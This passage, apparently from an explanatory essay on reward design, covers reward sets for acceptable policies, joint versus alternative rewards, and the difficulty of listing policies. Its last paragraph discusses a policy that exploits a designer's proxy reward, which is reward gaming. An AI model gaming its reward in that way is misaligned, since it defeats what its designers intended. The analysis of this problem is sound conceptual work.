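| "Judgment" twice | 1 | 0 | No |
| "Judgement" twice | 0 | 1 | No |
| One of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

The same construction works for any finite list of acceptable policies, with one reward for following each of them. It requires measuring "poor" against the best achievable return. That standard wrongly classed the robot's quick round of polishing and dusting as poor, but it is appropriate here because the professor objects to mixing. If the reference were instead an essay that uses "judgment" twice, the set would not settle whether the mixed essay is poor.

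Other tasks need a different rule for combining rewards. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* points out that no single reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy. Three rewards, one for each move, can do this if the player must score at least a third under every one. These rewards are joint requirements, whereas the rewards for the spelling rule are alternatives, and satisfying either is enough. An admissible set also contains alternatives, so a designer with several requirements should combine them within each reward or judge them by a separate rule.

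But policies are much harder to list than rewards. A robot with three possible actions in each of 20 states has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. Alice would have to describe the acceptable ones with a general rule, which, like any rule, would have vague terms and unforeseen cases. A list of policies also doesn't cover states that weren't in the original environment. Reward functions built from general features can extend to new states, although not always successfully. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

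Alice also still faces the difficulty about the written reward. A policy that exploits her proxy counts as gaming only if it is not on her list. Someone who thinks she meant the proxy literally would put every policy that maximizes it on the list, and to prove him wrong she needs the same fact about her intent as before.
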